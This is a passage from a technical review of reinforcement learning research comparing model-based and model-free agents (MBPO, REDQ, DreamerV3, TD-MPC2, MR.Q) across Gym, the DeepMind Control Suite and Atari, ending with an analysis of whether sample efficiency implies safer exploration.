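The 2018 PETS result is harder to explain this way. PETS has no value function, so its saving didn't come from updating one more often. Chen and colleagues also didn't test REDQ on the half-cheetah, the task on which PETS needed 8 times fewer samples than SAC and 125 times fewer than PPO. Much of the 125-fold gap probably arises because PPO discards data. On the four tasks tested, REDQ needed on average 5 times fewer samples than SAC. If it saved as much on the half-cheetah, PETS's advantage over the best model-free method would shrink from 8-fold to 1.6-fold.

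## The DeepMind Control Suite: the same algorithm fails and is repaired

The four tasks on which MBPO and REDQ did about equally well all come from OpenAI Gym, a collection of standard reinforcement learning tasks. The DeepMind Control Suite is another collection, with its own hoppers, walkers and humanoids, and also uses the MuJoCo physics engine. In *Stealing That Free Lunch*, Brett Barkley and David Fridovich-Keil ran MBPO and SAC with the same settings on six Gym tasks and fifteen Control Suite tasks. MBPO learned faster than SAC and ended with higher returns on the Gym tasks, but on six of the Control Suite tasks it never improved on its initial random policy.

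### Same settings, opposite results

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil used one-step rollouts, so the model's predictions were never fed back into it. On Gym, this version was as sample-efficient as the original MBPO with longer rollouts. In both suites, 95 per cent of the data in each training batch came from the model. Without that data, MBPO is the same as SAC, and SAC made progress on all six tasks where MBPO failed, so the model's data must have caused the failures.

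(The published settings list 20 updates per sample for both methods, although one passage describes SAC as making a single update. If both made 20, the comparison isolates the model better than most earlier ones did. But Chen and colleagues had found that ordinary SAC copes badly with 20 updates on hard tasks, so it would also be a weak opponent.)

The six tasks are standing and hopping for the one-legged hopper, standing and walking for the humanoid, and walking and running for the quadruped. A follow-up paper by the same researchers counts seven failures, even when it summarises the earlier results. Comparing the task names suggests that the seventh is running for the humanoid, but neither paper explains the change.

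On the remaining tasks, MBPO ranged from slower than SAC to about as fast. *Stealing That Free Lunch* goes further and claims that model-generated data hurt performance on all fifteen tasks.

A second model-based algorithm, Aligned Latent Models (ALM), had the same problem. ALM compresses each observation into a learned code, predicts how the code will change, and trains its policy on those predictions. Its value function learns only from real data. ALM also explores differently from MBPO. It builds on DDPG, which adds random noise to its actions, while MBPO builds on SAC, which learns a random policy. ALM does well on Gym but made no progress on the same six Control Suite tasks. It learned well when Barkley and Fridovich-Keil trained its policy on real data alone. The failure therefore isn't limited to MBPO. It doesn't affect every method that trains on predictions, however, since DreamerV3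 does very well on this suite.

MBPO was five years old by then, and other papers had cited it about 1,000 times. But only two earlier studies had reported running it on the Control Suite, and the only recorded failure was on the hopping task. One reason for so few studies may be that the original code was slow. At half a second per step, it would need 104 days on one graphics card for six runs of 500,000 steps on each of the six tasks. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil wrote a faster version that needed about four days.

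### Looking for the cause

The obvious suspect was an inaccurate model. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil measured its error as

‖ŷ − y‖ / ‖y‖ × 100 per cent

where y is the list of numbers that the model should have predicted, ŷ is its prediction, and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. On all six Gym tasks, the error settled well below 25 per cent. On the failing Control Suite tasks it settled above 25 per cent, and on the two hopper tasks above 100 per cent. A model that predicted zero for everything would have an error of exactly 100 per cent, so by this measure the hopper models were worse than useless. These were errors on the model's own training data, so they didn't arise from unfamiliar states.

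On hopper-stand and humanoid-stand, returns fell as the share of model-generated training data rose from zero towards 95 per cent. On humanoid-stand, even a small share severely reduced returns.

In 441 runs on these two tasks, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil varied the size of the model's networks, its learning rate, how often they retrained it and how much data it generated. Some settings made the model more accurate, but none led to consistent learning. The best run, on hopper-stand, briefly reached a return of 93 and then collapsed, whereas SAC averages 300 on that task after 50,000 steps.

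They then replaced the model with the simulator itself, so every one-step prediction was correct, and tested this on six tasks, including some where MBPO had already done reasonably well. MBPO could now learn where it had previously failed, but on four of the six tasks it still didn't consistently learn faster than SAC. This is hard to reconcile with the usual argument for models, because a perfect one-step model gives correct predictions even for actions the robot hasn't tried. If that doesn't reliably help, model error can't be the only problem, and a better model may have little to add on these tasks.

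Inaccurate value estimates were another possible cause of MBPO's failure. The estimates were far too low or stuck near zero on some tasks, and too high on the quadruped tasks. The extreme underestimates largely disappeared with the perfect model, which suggests that prediction errors were their main cause. Layer normalization, one of the two additions that stabilise DroQ, also made the estimates less extreme, but MBPO still couldn't consistently beat SAC.

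The last suspect was loss of plasticity, which means that a network gradually becomes worse at learning anything new after long training. The standard remedy is to reset the network's weights from time to time and let it relearn from the stored data. Resetting the model every 20,000 steps made no difference. Resetting the policy and value networks had mixed effects:

| Tasks | MBPO after adding resets |
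|---|---|
| Quadruped-walk, quadruped-run | far better than SAC without resets |
| Humanoid-walk | learned something, but less than SAC |
| Humanoid-stand and both hopper tasks | still no better than random |

SAC can use the same trick, however, and with resets it beat MBPO with resets on most of the tasks.

The suites differ in ways that could matter. Gym usually ends an episode when the robot falls over, whereas the Control Suite lets the episode continue. *Stealing That Free Lunch* cites an experiment in which Voelcker and colleagues removed this termination rule from Gym's hopper. MBPO then failed, but ALM still learned. ALM fails on the Control Suite's hopper, so the rule can't be the only difference that matters. Gym's humanoid also has stiffer, more strongly damped joints, and its simulator takes smaller time steps. The difference in reward size turned out to matter most for MBPO.

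### Rewards that shrank to nothing

*A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2026; first released in October 2025 and since revised) examines how MBPO's model learns. MBPO's policy and model affect each other, because a bad policy collects bad data, which makes the model worse. To study the model separately from the policy, the researchers had SAC collect the data. They trained three SAC agents on each of two tasks, Gym's Walker2d and the Control Suite's humanoid-stand, and kept the data from the best agent on each. They then fed this data to MBPO's model gradually, as if the model were learning alongside a competent agent.

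On humanoid-stand, the model predicted rewards close to zero even where the real rewards were clearly positive. MBPO's networks learn to predict the reward and the change in every state variable with a single loss. Rewards in the Control Suite lie between 0 and 1, while some state variables can change by much larger amounts. Suppose a joint's velocity typically changes by 5 per step and the reward is typically 0.5. A 10 per cent error then gives a squared error of 0.25 for the velocity and 0.0025 for the reward, so correcting the velocity error reduces the loss 100 times as much.

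This explanation is incomplete because MBPO's loss, like that of PETS, divides each squared error by the predicted variance, which should even out the differences once the variances fit the data. The diagnosis depends mainly on what happened when the researchers changed the scales.

Before each retraining, they normalized every state variable and the reward by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that all targets had a similar size. The program converted the predictions back afterwards. The error in the predicted rewards fell almost to zero. When MBPO then ran on humanoid-stand by itself, its value estimates rose as it explored, and its policy improved for the first time.

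An example with invented numbers shows how reward errors affect the value estimates. Suppose the robot stands well and earns 0.8 per step. With γ = 0.99, this is worth 0.8 / (1 − 0.99) = 80. If 95 per cent of the training data show a reward of zero for the same behaviour, the average reward is 0.04 and the learned value of standing is only 4. If the model predicts −0.05 instead of zero for that 95 per cent, the average falls to −0.0075 and the value to −0.75, although no state in the Control Suite has a negative reward. The policy then gets almost no training signal that favours standing over lying on the floor.

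This explains the estimates near zero well but can't by itself explain the most extreme ones, which were around −100 million. Because rewards were near zero, the value function must have amplified its own errors to produce those.

### Predicting the state instead of the change

Even with normalized targets, MBPO did worse than SAC on humanoid-stand. The model's predicted variances were also much higher there than on Walker2d, although both simulators are deterministic. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil therefore questioned whether the model should predict the change in the state, as it does in MBPO, PETS and PILCO. When they had it predict the next state directly, the variances fell sharply.

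The drop in variance may look more impressive than it is. Suppose a state variable has a standard deviation of 1, its change per step has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the model is typically off by 0.05. After normalization, the same error gives a variance of 0.25 for the change but 0.0025 for the state. If the researchers measured the variances on that scale, part of the drop comes from the change of units. The returns are better evidence because they don't depend on the units.

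The team tested all four combinations on the seven failing tasks, with three runs each:

| The model predicts | Targets normalized? | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Change in state | No | near random |
| Change in state | Yes | slightly better, but low |
| Next state | No | near random |
| Next state | Yes | high on five of the seven tasks |

Each change did little alone, but together they let MBPO beat SAC on all three humanoid tasks and both quadruped tasks, with the same settings as before. On the six Gym tasks, the repaired version did as well as the original. Networks with 400 units per layer instead of 200 raised returns further on some tasks, but the paper contradicts itself about which ones. The main text lists the quadruped tasks, while an appendix says only the humanoid tasks improved.

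The reward problem is easier to explain than why predicting the change in state is a bad choice here. Predicting the change helps most when consecutive states barely differ. Steps are longer in the Control Suite than in Gym, so more happens between two observations, which may weaken that advantage.

The hopper tasks remained unsolved. The Control Suite's hopper has a contact sensor whose reading jumps when the foot touches the ground. Suppose it reads 0 in the air and 10 on the ground, and the model can't predict which comes next. A single Gaussian fitted to both readings has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 5, so most simulated readings are values the real sensor never gives. When the researchers removed the sensor, the repaired MBPO matched SAC on standing but not on hopping. A better model of the sensor may not be enough to close that gap, because MBPO also did worse than SAC on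 the hopper tasks when its predictions were perfect.

### Filtering by uncertainty did not help

Several later methods try to reduce the effect of model errors on MBPO by using only predictions on which the networks in the ensemble largely agree. Like PETS, they use disagreement between the networks as a sign that a prediction may be wrong. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tested two such methods on humanoid-stand.

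M2AC ranks the simulated samples by how far one network's prediction differs from those of the others. In this experiment it kept the least uncertain half and reduced each sample's reward in proportion to its uncertainty. MACURA discards every simulated sample on which the networks disagree by more than a threshold that it adjusts during training, so it can reject all of them.

Neither method did better than a random policy. Both learned when the researchers gave them the repaired model and left the filters unchanged.

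An ensemble can only reveal errors on which its members differ. All seven of MBPO's networks learned from the same badly scaled targets, so they could all make the same mistake of predicting a reward near zero. MACURA's measure, as the paper describes it, compares only the predicted next states, so a wrong reward wouldn't affect it. M2AC's penalty makes the problem slightly worse, because it lowers rewards that are already too low.

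The experiment is a weaker test of filtering in general, particularly for MACURA. Its threshold was five times the 95th percentile of the disagreement, averaged over training so far. Unless disagreement rises steeply during training, at least 95 per cent of the samples, and probably nearly all, will fall below it. The factor of five comes from MACURA's original settings for Gym's humanoid, but the factor ranged from 0.3 to 30 across tasks, and the researchers didn't tune it for this one. M2AC always keeps half of the samples, however bad they are. A stricter filter might have rejected most of the harmful data, but MBPO would then have been little more than SAC.

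### What happens to the general claim

With MBPO, the robot in humanoid-stand never learned to stand, although the Gym results suggested that MBPO would save samples there. A sample-efficiency ratio from Gym is thus a poor guide even to a similar robot in the same physics engine. Researchers had also unintentionally fitted the settings behind those ratios to Gym, because every task they tested worked without reward normalization.

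However, the repaired version of MBPO still takes 95 per cent of its training data from a learned model, and on five tasks this made it better than SAC. On those tasks, MBPO had failed because of how the programmers defined the model's targets, not because it learned from predictions.

How much a model helps on this suite is still uncertain. The researchers tested the repair on the seven tasks where MBPO had failed completely, but not on the other eight, where it had matched SAC or learned more slowly. They also compared it only with ordinary SAC, and not with REDQ, DroQ or SAC with periodic resets, any of which might be a stronger baseline. On Gym, REDQ matched MBPO without using a model, and it might also match the repaired MBPO here. It is also unknown whether the repair would fix ALM, whose value function is never trained on predicted rewards.

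The performance of model-free methods can also depend on the benchmark. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil cite a study by Palenicek and colleagues of CrossQ, the method with which the HoneyBadger robot learned to walk in eight minutes. CrossQ was brittle on the Control Suite until the team added a step that controls the size of the network's weights.

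## Atari and wide benchmark suites: model-based and model-free agents compared

In the earlier tests on simulated robots, the agent received a short list of joint angles and velocities. An Atari agent sees the screen, so a model of the game has to predict whole images or a compressed version of them. In 2019, a model-based agent called SimPLe learned to play Atari games fairly well from about two hours of experience per game. The same year, three DeepMind researchers got better results from a model-free agent by changing a few of its settings.

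Later researchers built agents that work on both robots and games. One of them, MR.Q, learns to predict what will happen next but never plans with its predictions or trains on them. Its results make it less clear what a "model-based advantage" is.

### Atari with 100,000 samples per game

The Atari 100k test gives an agent about 100,000 samples in each of 26 games. The game repeats every action for four frames, so this comes to 400,000 frames, or a little under two hours of play. Researchers convert each result to a human-normalized score:

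(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

If random play earns 100 points and a human player earns 1,100, an agent with 600 points gets a normalized score of 50 per cent.

In *Learning Transformer-based World Models with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, Burchi and Timofte (2025) describe SimPLe as one of the earliest model-based agents to learn from images. Its network predicts the next frame and the reward from the previous frames and an action. SimPLe then trains a PPO policy only on these predicted frames and rewards.

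SimPLe's main model-free opponent was Rainbow. Rainbow adds six refinements to DQN, which is Q-learning with a neural network and a replay buffer. Its published settings were meant for 50 million samples per game, about 500 times as many as this test allows. van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, adapted them to the smaller budget:

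| Setting | Published Rainbow | Retuned Rainbow |
|---|---|---|
| Real samples per update | 4 | 1 |
| Samples collected before learning starts | 20,000 | 1,600 |
| Steps in the multi-step return | 3 | 20 |
| Updates within 100,000 samples | 20,000 | 98,400 |

The last row follows from the first two. With the published settings, a fifth of the budget is gone before Rainbow learns anything.

A multi-step return adds up several real rewards before it adds the agent's value estimate. In the five-cell corridor, one-step Q-learning needed five traversals to carry the reward back to the first cell, while a five-step return would do it in one update. The drawback is that the recorded rewards depend on actions that an older, worse policy chose.

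The retuned Rainbow matched SimPLe's final score after 70,000 samples, and by 100,000 its median score across the games was roughly 25 per cent higher. It outscored SimPLe on 17 of the 26 games. It also needed less computation, because it replayed 3.2 million stored samples while SimPLe generated 15.2 million with a large network.

SimPLe's apparent advantage over Rainbow therefore came largely from Rainbow settings that didn't suit the budget. The result doesn't show that models are useless on Atari. Van Hasselt and colleagues tuned Rainbow on the same games they reported and compared it with only one early model-based agent, which still did at least as well on nine games.

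### Replay as a model that is never wrong

van Hasselt and colleagues had a reason to expect this result. Like Moerland and colleagues, they regard a replay buffer as a kind of model, and for the states and actions it contains, its predictions are recorded facts. A perfect model of the recorded data would return the same samples, so training on its output would amount to replay. A learned network makes errors. If an agent uses it only to generate samples from recorded states for an otherwise model-free update, they argue, it should probably learn no better than it would from replay.

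An experiment in a small maze compared a Q-learner that used replay with an agent that trained on a learned model's predictions. Both improved by similar amounts as they made more updates per real step.

The argument is incomplete because a learned model, unlike a replay buffer, can also predict the results of untried actions. But REDQ did about as well as MBPO with replay alone, so these predictions may be less useful than they seem.

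Training on predictions can also be unstable, even with a perfect model. Suppose there are two states and no rewards, so both states have a true value of 0. The agent estimates the value of state 1 as w and the value of state 2 as 2w, so it has to learn only w. From either state, the next state is equally likely to be state 1 or state 2.

If w is 1 and γ is 0.99, the training target in both states is 0.99 × 1.5 = 1.485. In state 1 the estimate is 1, so an update raises w. In state 2 the estimate is 2, so an update lowers w, by about twice as much because the estimate there changes twice as fast with w. If the agent trains on both states equally often, w shrinks towards 0, as it should. But if state 1 makes up more than 68 per cent of the training data, the increases outweigh the decreases and w grows without limit.

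A buffer could hold that many copies of state 1 if older policies spent most of their time there. The model would still predict the next state correctly, but its predictions would keep leading to state 2, which the agent rarely trains on. Plain replay avoids this mismatch, because if 90 per cent of the states in a buffer are state 1, about 90 per cent of its recorded transitions also lead to state 1. Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that uniform replay of whole episodes is stable when the agent evaluates the recorded behaviour with linear estimates like these. They add that learning with a model is not always unstable, and that SimPLe was stable enough to learn well.

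### Planning forwards and backwards

They expect learned models to be more useful for choosing actions. A planner starts from the current state, which is rarely in the replay buffer in a rich environment, and compares actions the agent has never tried there. Model errors do less harm here because the agent doesn't train on the plan, and acting on a bad plan produces real data that corrects the model, as in PETS.

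The idea was tested in a grid world of four connected rooms. The agent learned a table of transitions, searched a fixed number of steps ahead and used ordinary Q-values for states beyond that. The deeper it searched, the fewer steps it needed to complete 100 episodes.

They also expect backward models to help with credit assignment, which means working out which earlier actions led to a reward. A backward model takes a recorded state and predicts a state and action that could have led to it. The agent then updates the value of that earlier state. Errors in a backward model probably do less harm than errors in a forward model, because the agent updates a state that may not exist instead of giving a real state a false value.

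In the four-rooms environment, backward planning led to faster learning than forward planning, both with and without random moves. With one random move in five, forward planning never reached the best policy. But backward planning showed no advantage over replay. Without random moves, it kept up with replay early on and ended slightly worse.

### Atari 100k after SimPLe

EfficientZero (2021) uses its model to choose actions. According to Burchi and Timofte, it is a sample-efficient version of MuZero, an agent that plays chess, shogi and Go at a superhuman level. MuZero's model predicts only the quantities that matter for planning. A tree search uses the model to simulate sequences of actions and counts how often it tries each possible next action. These counts are usually a better guide than the policy network's output, so the agent trains the network to match them.

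BBF (2023), short for "Bigger, Better, Faster", has no such search. Its paper's title claims human-level play with human-level efficiency. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025) lists BBF among the model-free methods that predict future states in compressed form to learn better features. The leading model-based and model-free agents on this test thus both used predictions.

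Burchi and Timofte's own agent, TWISTER, reached a mean score of 162 per cent and a median of 77 per cent in 2025. The mean is much higher because a few games with very high scores can dominate it. TWISTER scored well below the human reference on half of the games.

The TWISTER paper reports the agent's mean score as a record among methods without look-ahead search, a group that excludes EfficientZero. Its chart of published scores covers only model-based agents, so it doesn't show whether TWISTER also beat BBF.

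TWISTER is a variant of the model-based agent Dreamer. Burchi and Timofte noticed that a network can predict the next state in a game without learning much, because consecutive states are nearly identical. So they also trained the network to pick out the true state up to ten steps ahead from many candidates, given the actions in between. This improves the network's features, but TWISTER still generates its simulated training data by predicting one step at a time.

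In *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Burchi, Dharejo and Timofte (2026) keep training the model while testing the agent, so that the model can remember the current episode. They claim a new record on a set of maze tasks that require memory. On Atari 100k, they claim only that the method maintains its strong performance, which is unsurprising because most Atari games show everything important on the screen.

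### How DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 use their models

DreamerV3 (2023) is a later version of Dreamer. Its model predicts the next compressed code, the reward, and whether the episode will continue. According to Burchi and colleagues, the model simulates 15 steps from every state in a batch of recorded sequences, choosing actions with the current policy, and the agent uses the results to update its policy and value function. It doesn't search for a plan when it acts. DreamerV3 resembles MBPO in this respect, but it simulates codes instead of joint angles.

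DreamerV3 can use the same settings on very different tasks partly because it compresses large rewards with the function

symlog(x) = sign(x) · log(1 + |x|)

A reward of 1 becomes 0.69 and a reward of 1,000 becomes 6.9, so games with high scores don't overwhelm the training. (Badly matched scales were one of the reasons MBPO failed on the Control Suite.)

*TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) presents an agent that plans before every action, as PETS does. It compresses observations into a code but never learns to reconstruct them. Its model only has to predict the next code, the reward and the value, because details that affect none of these don't matter for control.

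To choose an action, TD-MPC2 samples many action sequences of length H and scores each one as

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(H−1) r_(H−1) + γ^H Q(z_H, a_H)

Here r₀ to r_(H−1) are the predicted rewards, z_H is the predicted code at the end of the plan, and Q is a learned estimate of the total reward after that point. TD-MPC2 then narrows its search much as PETS does, but a learned policy generates some of the action sequences.

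PETS does not estimate the value of what happens after its planning horizon, so it ignores any later reward. Suppose a robot plans three steps ahead with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. A dive forward earns 1 per step and ends in a fall with no further reward. Steady walking earns 0.8 per step for as long as it continues. Over three steps, the dive scores 2.97 and walking scores 2.38, so PETS would choose the dive. TD-MPC2 would choose walking because it adds the value of continuing to walk, which is about 78 after discounting.

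Hansen and colleagues tested TD-MPC2 on 104 robot-control tasks with the same settings throughout. Across three runs per task, it learned faster overall and reached higher performance than SAC and DreamerV3. Part of its success may come from how it estimates value rather than from planning, since it trains five value functions and uses the lower estimate from two picked at random, as REDQ does with ten.

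### MR.Q learns to predict but doesn't plan

Fujimoto and colleagues suspected that agents like these benefit mainly from the features they learn while predicting. Their agent, MR.Q, learns to predict in a similar way but uses its predictions only to learn features.

MR.Q's encoder turns the state s into a vector z_s, then combines z_s with the action a into a second vector, z_sa. A linear layer uses z_sa to predict the next state's vector, the reward and whether the episode ends. MR.Q trains the encoder on recorded sequences of five steps, using each predicted state vector to make the next prediction.

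The value function takes z_sa as input, and the policy takes z_s. Both learn with a modified TD3, a model-free method related to DDPG. The value function trains only on real samples from a replay buffer, with one update per sample, and training it doesn't change the encoder.

The idea comes from a result about linear value estimates. Suppose the value of a state and action is a weighted sum of the features z_sa, with weights w. A model-free learner can find w by repeatedly moving its estimates towards the reward plus the discounted next estimate. A model-based learner can instead fit one linear function to the rewards and another to the next features, then add up the predicted discounted rewards over all future steps. With the same features and data, both methods find the same w.

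An example with a single feature and γ = 0.5 shows why. The data contain two samples:

| Feature now | Reward | Next feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |

- The model-free learner settles where its updates cancel out. That happens at w = (1·1 + 2·0) / [(1² + 2²) − 0.5·(1·2 + 2·1)] = 1/3.
- The model-based learner predicts the reward as 0.2 times the feature and the next feature as 0.8 times the current one, which are the best linear fits. Adding up the discounted rewards gives w = 0.2 / (1 − 0.5·0.8) = 1/3.

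The model in this example is poor, predicting rewards of 0.2 and 0.4 instead of 1 and 0. But the model-free learner has the same problem, because a single feature can't describe the data. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that the error in the value estimate is limited by how badly the features predict rewards and next features. Better features would help both learners equally, and training an encoder to make these predictions is one way to find them.

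MR.Q departs from this theory by predicting the code of the next state without the next action, and by using a neural network as its value function. When Fujimoto and colleagues made the value function linear, performance fell sharply on every benchmark. The theory explains why prediction might help, but it doesn't guarantee MR.Q's results.

### The comparison over 118 environments

Fujimoto and colleagues ran MR.Q with the same settings on 118 environments, ten times each, and compared the average scores:

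| Benchmark | Tasks | Samples | MR.Q | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 | PPO | Best specialised method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym robots | 5 | 1 million | 1.46 | 0.76 | 1.04 | 0.45 | 1.57 (TD7) |
| Control Suite, joint readings | 28 | 500,000 | 835 | 530 | 783 | 254 | 566 (TD7) |
| Control Suite, camera images | 28 | 500,000 | 602 | 463 | 492 | 110 | 510 (DrQ-v2) |
| Atari | 57 | 2.5 million | 2.54 | 3.74 | not tested | −0.09 | 1.08 (Rainbow) |

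Gym scores are normalized so that 1 equals TD3's score, and Atari scores so that 1 equals the human score. Control Suite scores have a maximum of 1,000. TD7, DrQ-v2 and Rainbow are all model-free.

MR.Q had the highest average on both versions of the Control Suite and came close to TD7 on Gym. On these robot tasks, it beat two well-known agents that use planning and simulated data, though it uses neither. The comparison fixes the number of samples, so it doesn't show how many fewer samples MR.Q would need to reach a given score.

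DreamerV3 was clearly better on Atari, with a model that has 40 times as many parameters as MR.Q. A few games exaggerate its lead in the mean. In Up'n Down, DreamerV3 scored about 25 times the human level and MR.Q 6.5 times, which accounts for more than a quarter of the difference in the mean. But DreamerV3 also led in the median, by 1.25 to 0.96. The scores come from DreamerV3's own designers, and no experiment here separates the effect of its size from that of its simulated training. Each agent had 25 times as many samples per game as Atari 100k allows.

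The same DreamerV3 learned almost nothing on the Control Suite's dog and humanoid tasks within 500,000 samples. On the humanoid standing task, it scored 5 out of 1,000, while TD-MPC2 scored 658 and MR.Q 868. TD7 ranked first on Gym but scored well below MR.Q and TD-MPC2 on the Control Suite. Results on one benchmark poorly predict results on another for both model-based and model-free agents, not only for MBPO.

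To measure the effect of prediction, Fujimoto and colleagues removed it from MR.Q and trained the encoder together with the value function. The average score fell by 0.56 on Gym, by about 190 points on the Control Suite with joint readings, and by about 70 points with images. On Atari, where the runs were shorter, it fell by 0.78.

Most of the drop in performance on the Control Suite came from the hardest robots. The dog's running score fell from 569 to 68 and the humanoid's walking score from 662 to 84, while scores on many simpler tasks hardly changed. Predicting several steps ahead mattered less than predicting at all. When MR.Q predicted only one step ahead instead of several, it did slightly better on Gym and about as well on the Control Suite with joint readings, but clearly worse on Atari.

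### One agent for 200 tasks

In *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026), again including Fujimoto, compared MR.Q with Newt, a recent model-based agent designed for multitask learning. They trained each agent on many tasks at once and gave it a text description of its current task.

MR.Q matched or beat Newt on all ten groups of tasks when separate agents were trained on each group with a budget of 10 million samples. On a combined set of 200 tasks, MR.Q had a normalized score of 0.11 to Newt's 0.08 after 2 million samples, but the two agents finished with similar scores.

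The features MR.Q had learned also helped with new tasks. After training on the 200 tasks, each agent trained separately on 28 new ones for 200,000 samples. MR.Q's average score rose from 0.13 to 0.62 and Newt's from 0.09 to 0.55, and MR.Q scored higher than Newt on 17 of the 28.

Earlier tests of Newt used 100 million samples. If its settings suit that budget, it may be at the same disadvantage in this comparison as Rainbow was against SimPLe. MR.Q still did at least as well as Newt in longer runs of up to 50 million samples, but that is only half the original budget.

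Obando-Ceron and colleagues also ran plain TD3, with no encoder and no prediction, on four groups of tasks. MR.Q beat TD3 on three, but TD3 matched or beat Newt on all four. MR.Q's advantage over Newt therefore can't be due to prediction alone.

A simpler experiment better isolates the effect of prediction. The researchers added predictive training to PPO on the half-cheetah and the humanoid, at four network sizes. PPO improved at every size, although it neither planned nor trained on simulated data. Without predictive training, larger networks improved PPO little or not at all.

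### What "model-based advantage" can mean

MR.Q learns to predict much the same things as DreamerV3, but it counts as model-free because it doesn't plan with its predictions or use them as training data. Fujimoto and colleagues write that it blurs the boundary between model-based and model-free methods. Whether its success counts for or against models depends on what is supposed to give model-based methods their advantage.

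MR.Q is evidence against the narrow claim that model-based agents get their advantage from using the model to plan or simulate, at least for simulated robots. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 use their models to predict only a short way ahead and rely on value functions to estimate rewards beyond that, so much of their success may come from parts that MR.Q also has. Fujimoto and colleagues accept that planning could matter more in harder problems, such as Go.

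The narrow reading still fits PETS. It has no value function and no encoder, so better features can't explain why it learned the half-cheetah task with fewer samples than SAC.

On a broad reading, the advantage comes from learning to predict. A reward is a single number per step, and in many games it is almost always zero. The next observation contains much more information, so an agent that predicts it learns from every sample, even when the reward is zero. On this reading, both MR.Q and PPO's gains from predictive training are evidence for model learning. But these experiments only compare agents trained to predict with agents given no extra training task, so another task that teaches useful features might work as well.

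The broad reading explains more of the results for agents that have a value function. A direct test would be to switch one agent's planning on and off while leaving its predictive training unchanged. Comparing MR.Q with TD-MPC2 doesn't isolate the effect of planning, because the two also differ in their networks, losses and exploration.

When the goal changes, PETS can keep its whole model, as in the experiment with the simulated jet. MR.Q could keep much of what its encoder has learned, but would have to learn its value function and policy again from new rewards.

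## The argument from fewer samples to safer exploration

The benefits of fewer samples discussed so far are less time and less wear. An agent that can damage things while it learns also takes a risk with every sample, so a method that needs fewer samples might do less harm. Several papers on safe exploration give this as a reason to learn a model.

### Safe exploration as a constrained problem

Exploration means taking actions that don't look best but teach the agent about its environment. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) points out that this is dangerous because the agent poorly understands the consequences of such actions. An Atari agent that explores badly loses some points, but a robot helicopter may fly into the ground. Common exploration methods do nothing to avoid dangerous actions. Some pick actions at random, and others assume an untried action is good until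 it turns out to be bad. A method that follows one exploratory plan for a long time could do even more damage than random actions.

Designers often solve the problem by hand. They might program the helicopter to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, but nobody could list every possible failure of an agent that runs a power grid.

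Researchers usually describe the problem as a constrained Markov decision process. At each step the environment returns a cost as well as a reward, often 1 in a harmful state and 0 elsewhere. The agent looks for the policy π that

maximises J(π) subject to J^c(π) ≤ d

where J is the expected total reward of an episode, J^c is its expected total cost, and d is the limit.

The limit d can be generous. *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (As, Krause and Sukhija, 2024) sets d to zero in its theory. Its experiments are on Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot steers around obstacles, and use the benchmark's customary limit of 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. If each harmful step counts as 1 toward the limit, an agent that stays exactly at the limit for all 5 million training steps spends 125,000 of them in harmful states.

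Because the limit applies to an average, it also allows rare disasters. An agent that avoids harmful states in 39 episodes but spends all 1,000 steps of the fortieth in them has an average cost of 25. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) argue in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* that limiting the average isn't good enough for tasks like avoiding collisions, where a single violation can be catastrophic.

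The definition also covers only the policy that the agent ends up with. Safety during learning is a stricter requirement, because every policy that the agent uses to collect data has to stay within the limit:

J^c(π_n) ≤ d for every training round n

A robot that falls off a ledge 900 times during training and never afterward has a safe final policy, but it didn't explore safely. According to As and colleagues, an agent that explores safely has to estimate a set of safe policies, improve its policy within that set, and gradually enlarge the set.

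### Four premises

The case for using a model rests on four claims:

1. The harm done in training grows with the number of real samples.
2. Model-based agents need fewer real samples.
3. A model lets an agent predict a dangerous outcome before it acts.
4. The model's uncertainty shows where its predictions can't be trusted.

Amodei and colleagues proposed something close to the first and third in 2016. They argued that an agent has fewer opportunities for catastrophe if it explores in simulation, and that an agent with a model can check whether an action would take it outside a region known to be safe. DeepMind's *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (2019) similarly contrasts model-free methods, which learn by trial and error, with planners that anticipate the consequences of their actions.

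Papers on safe exploration often cite the PETS paper, by Chua and colleagues, for the claim that model-based learning needs fewer samples. As and colleagues cite it, along with PILCO, Dreamer and H-UCRL, when they call model-based learning more sample-efficient and therefore better suited to learning online. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, cite it when they present models as a common way to learn from less data. In the next sentence they add that an agent can use a model to plan ahead and avoid dangerous actions. Other papers cite PETS for its ensemble of networks, as Luo and Ma (2021) do in *Learning Barrier Certificates*.

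The PETS experiments had no safety constraints and did not count accidents. Even if the ratios of 8 and 125 were exact, they would support only the claim that PETS needs fewer samples. The further claim that fewer samples mean less harm needs its own evidence.

### From samples to accidents

The number of violations is the number of samples multiplied by the average violation rate, and a fast learner may have a higher rate. Some invented numbers show how much this matters:

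| Learner | Samples | Violation rate | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 125 times fewer samples | 8,000 | 5% | 400 |
| 8 times fewer samples | 125,000 | 5% | 6,250 |

If the fast learner uses 125 times fewer samples than the slow learner, it has only 2.5 times fewer violations. If it uses 8 times fewer samples, the PETS paper's ratio for SAC, it has over six times as many violations as the slow learner.

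The fast learner could plausibly have a higher average violation rate because every agent starts out untrained. The slow learner may have begun just as badly, with 400 violations in its first 8,000 steps, and then had only 600 more in the remaining 992,000. In that case, the fast learner skips the long, fairly safe later part of training but still goes through the dangerous beginning.

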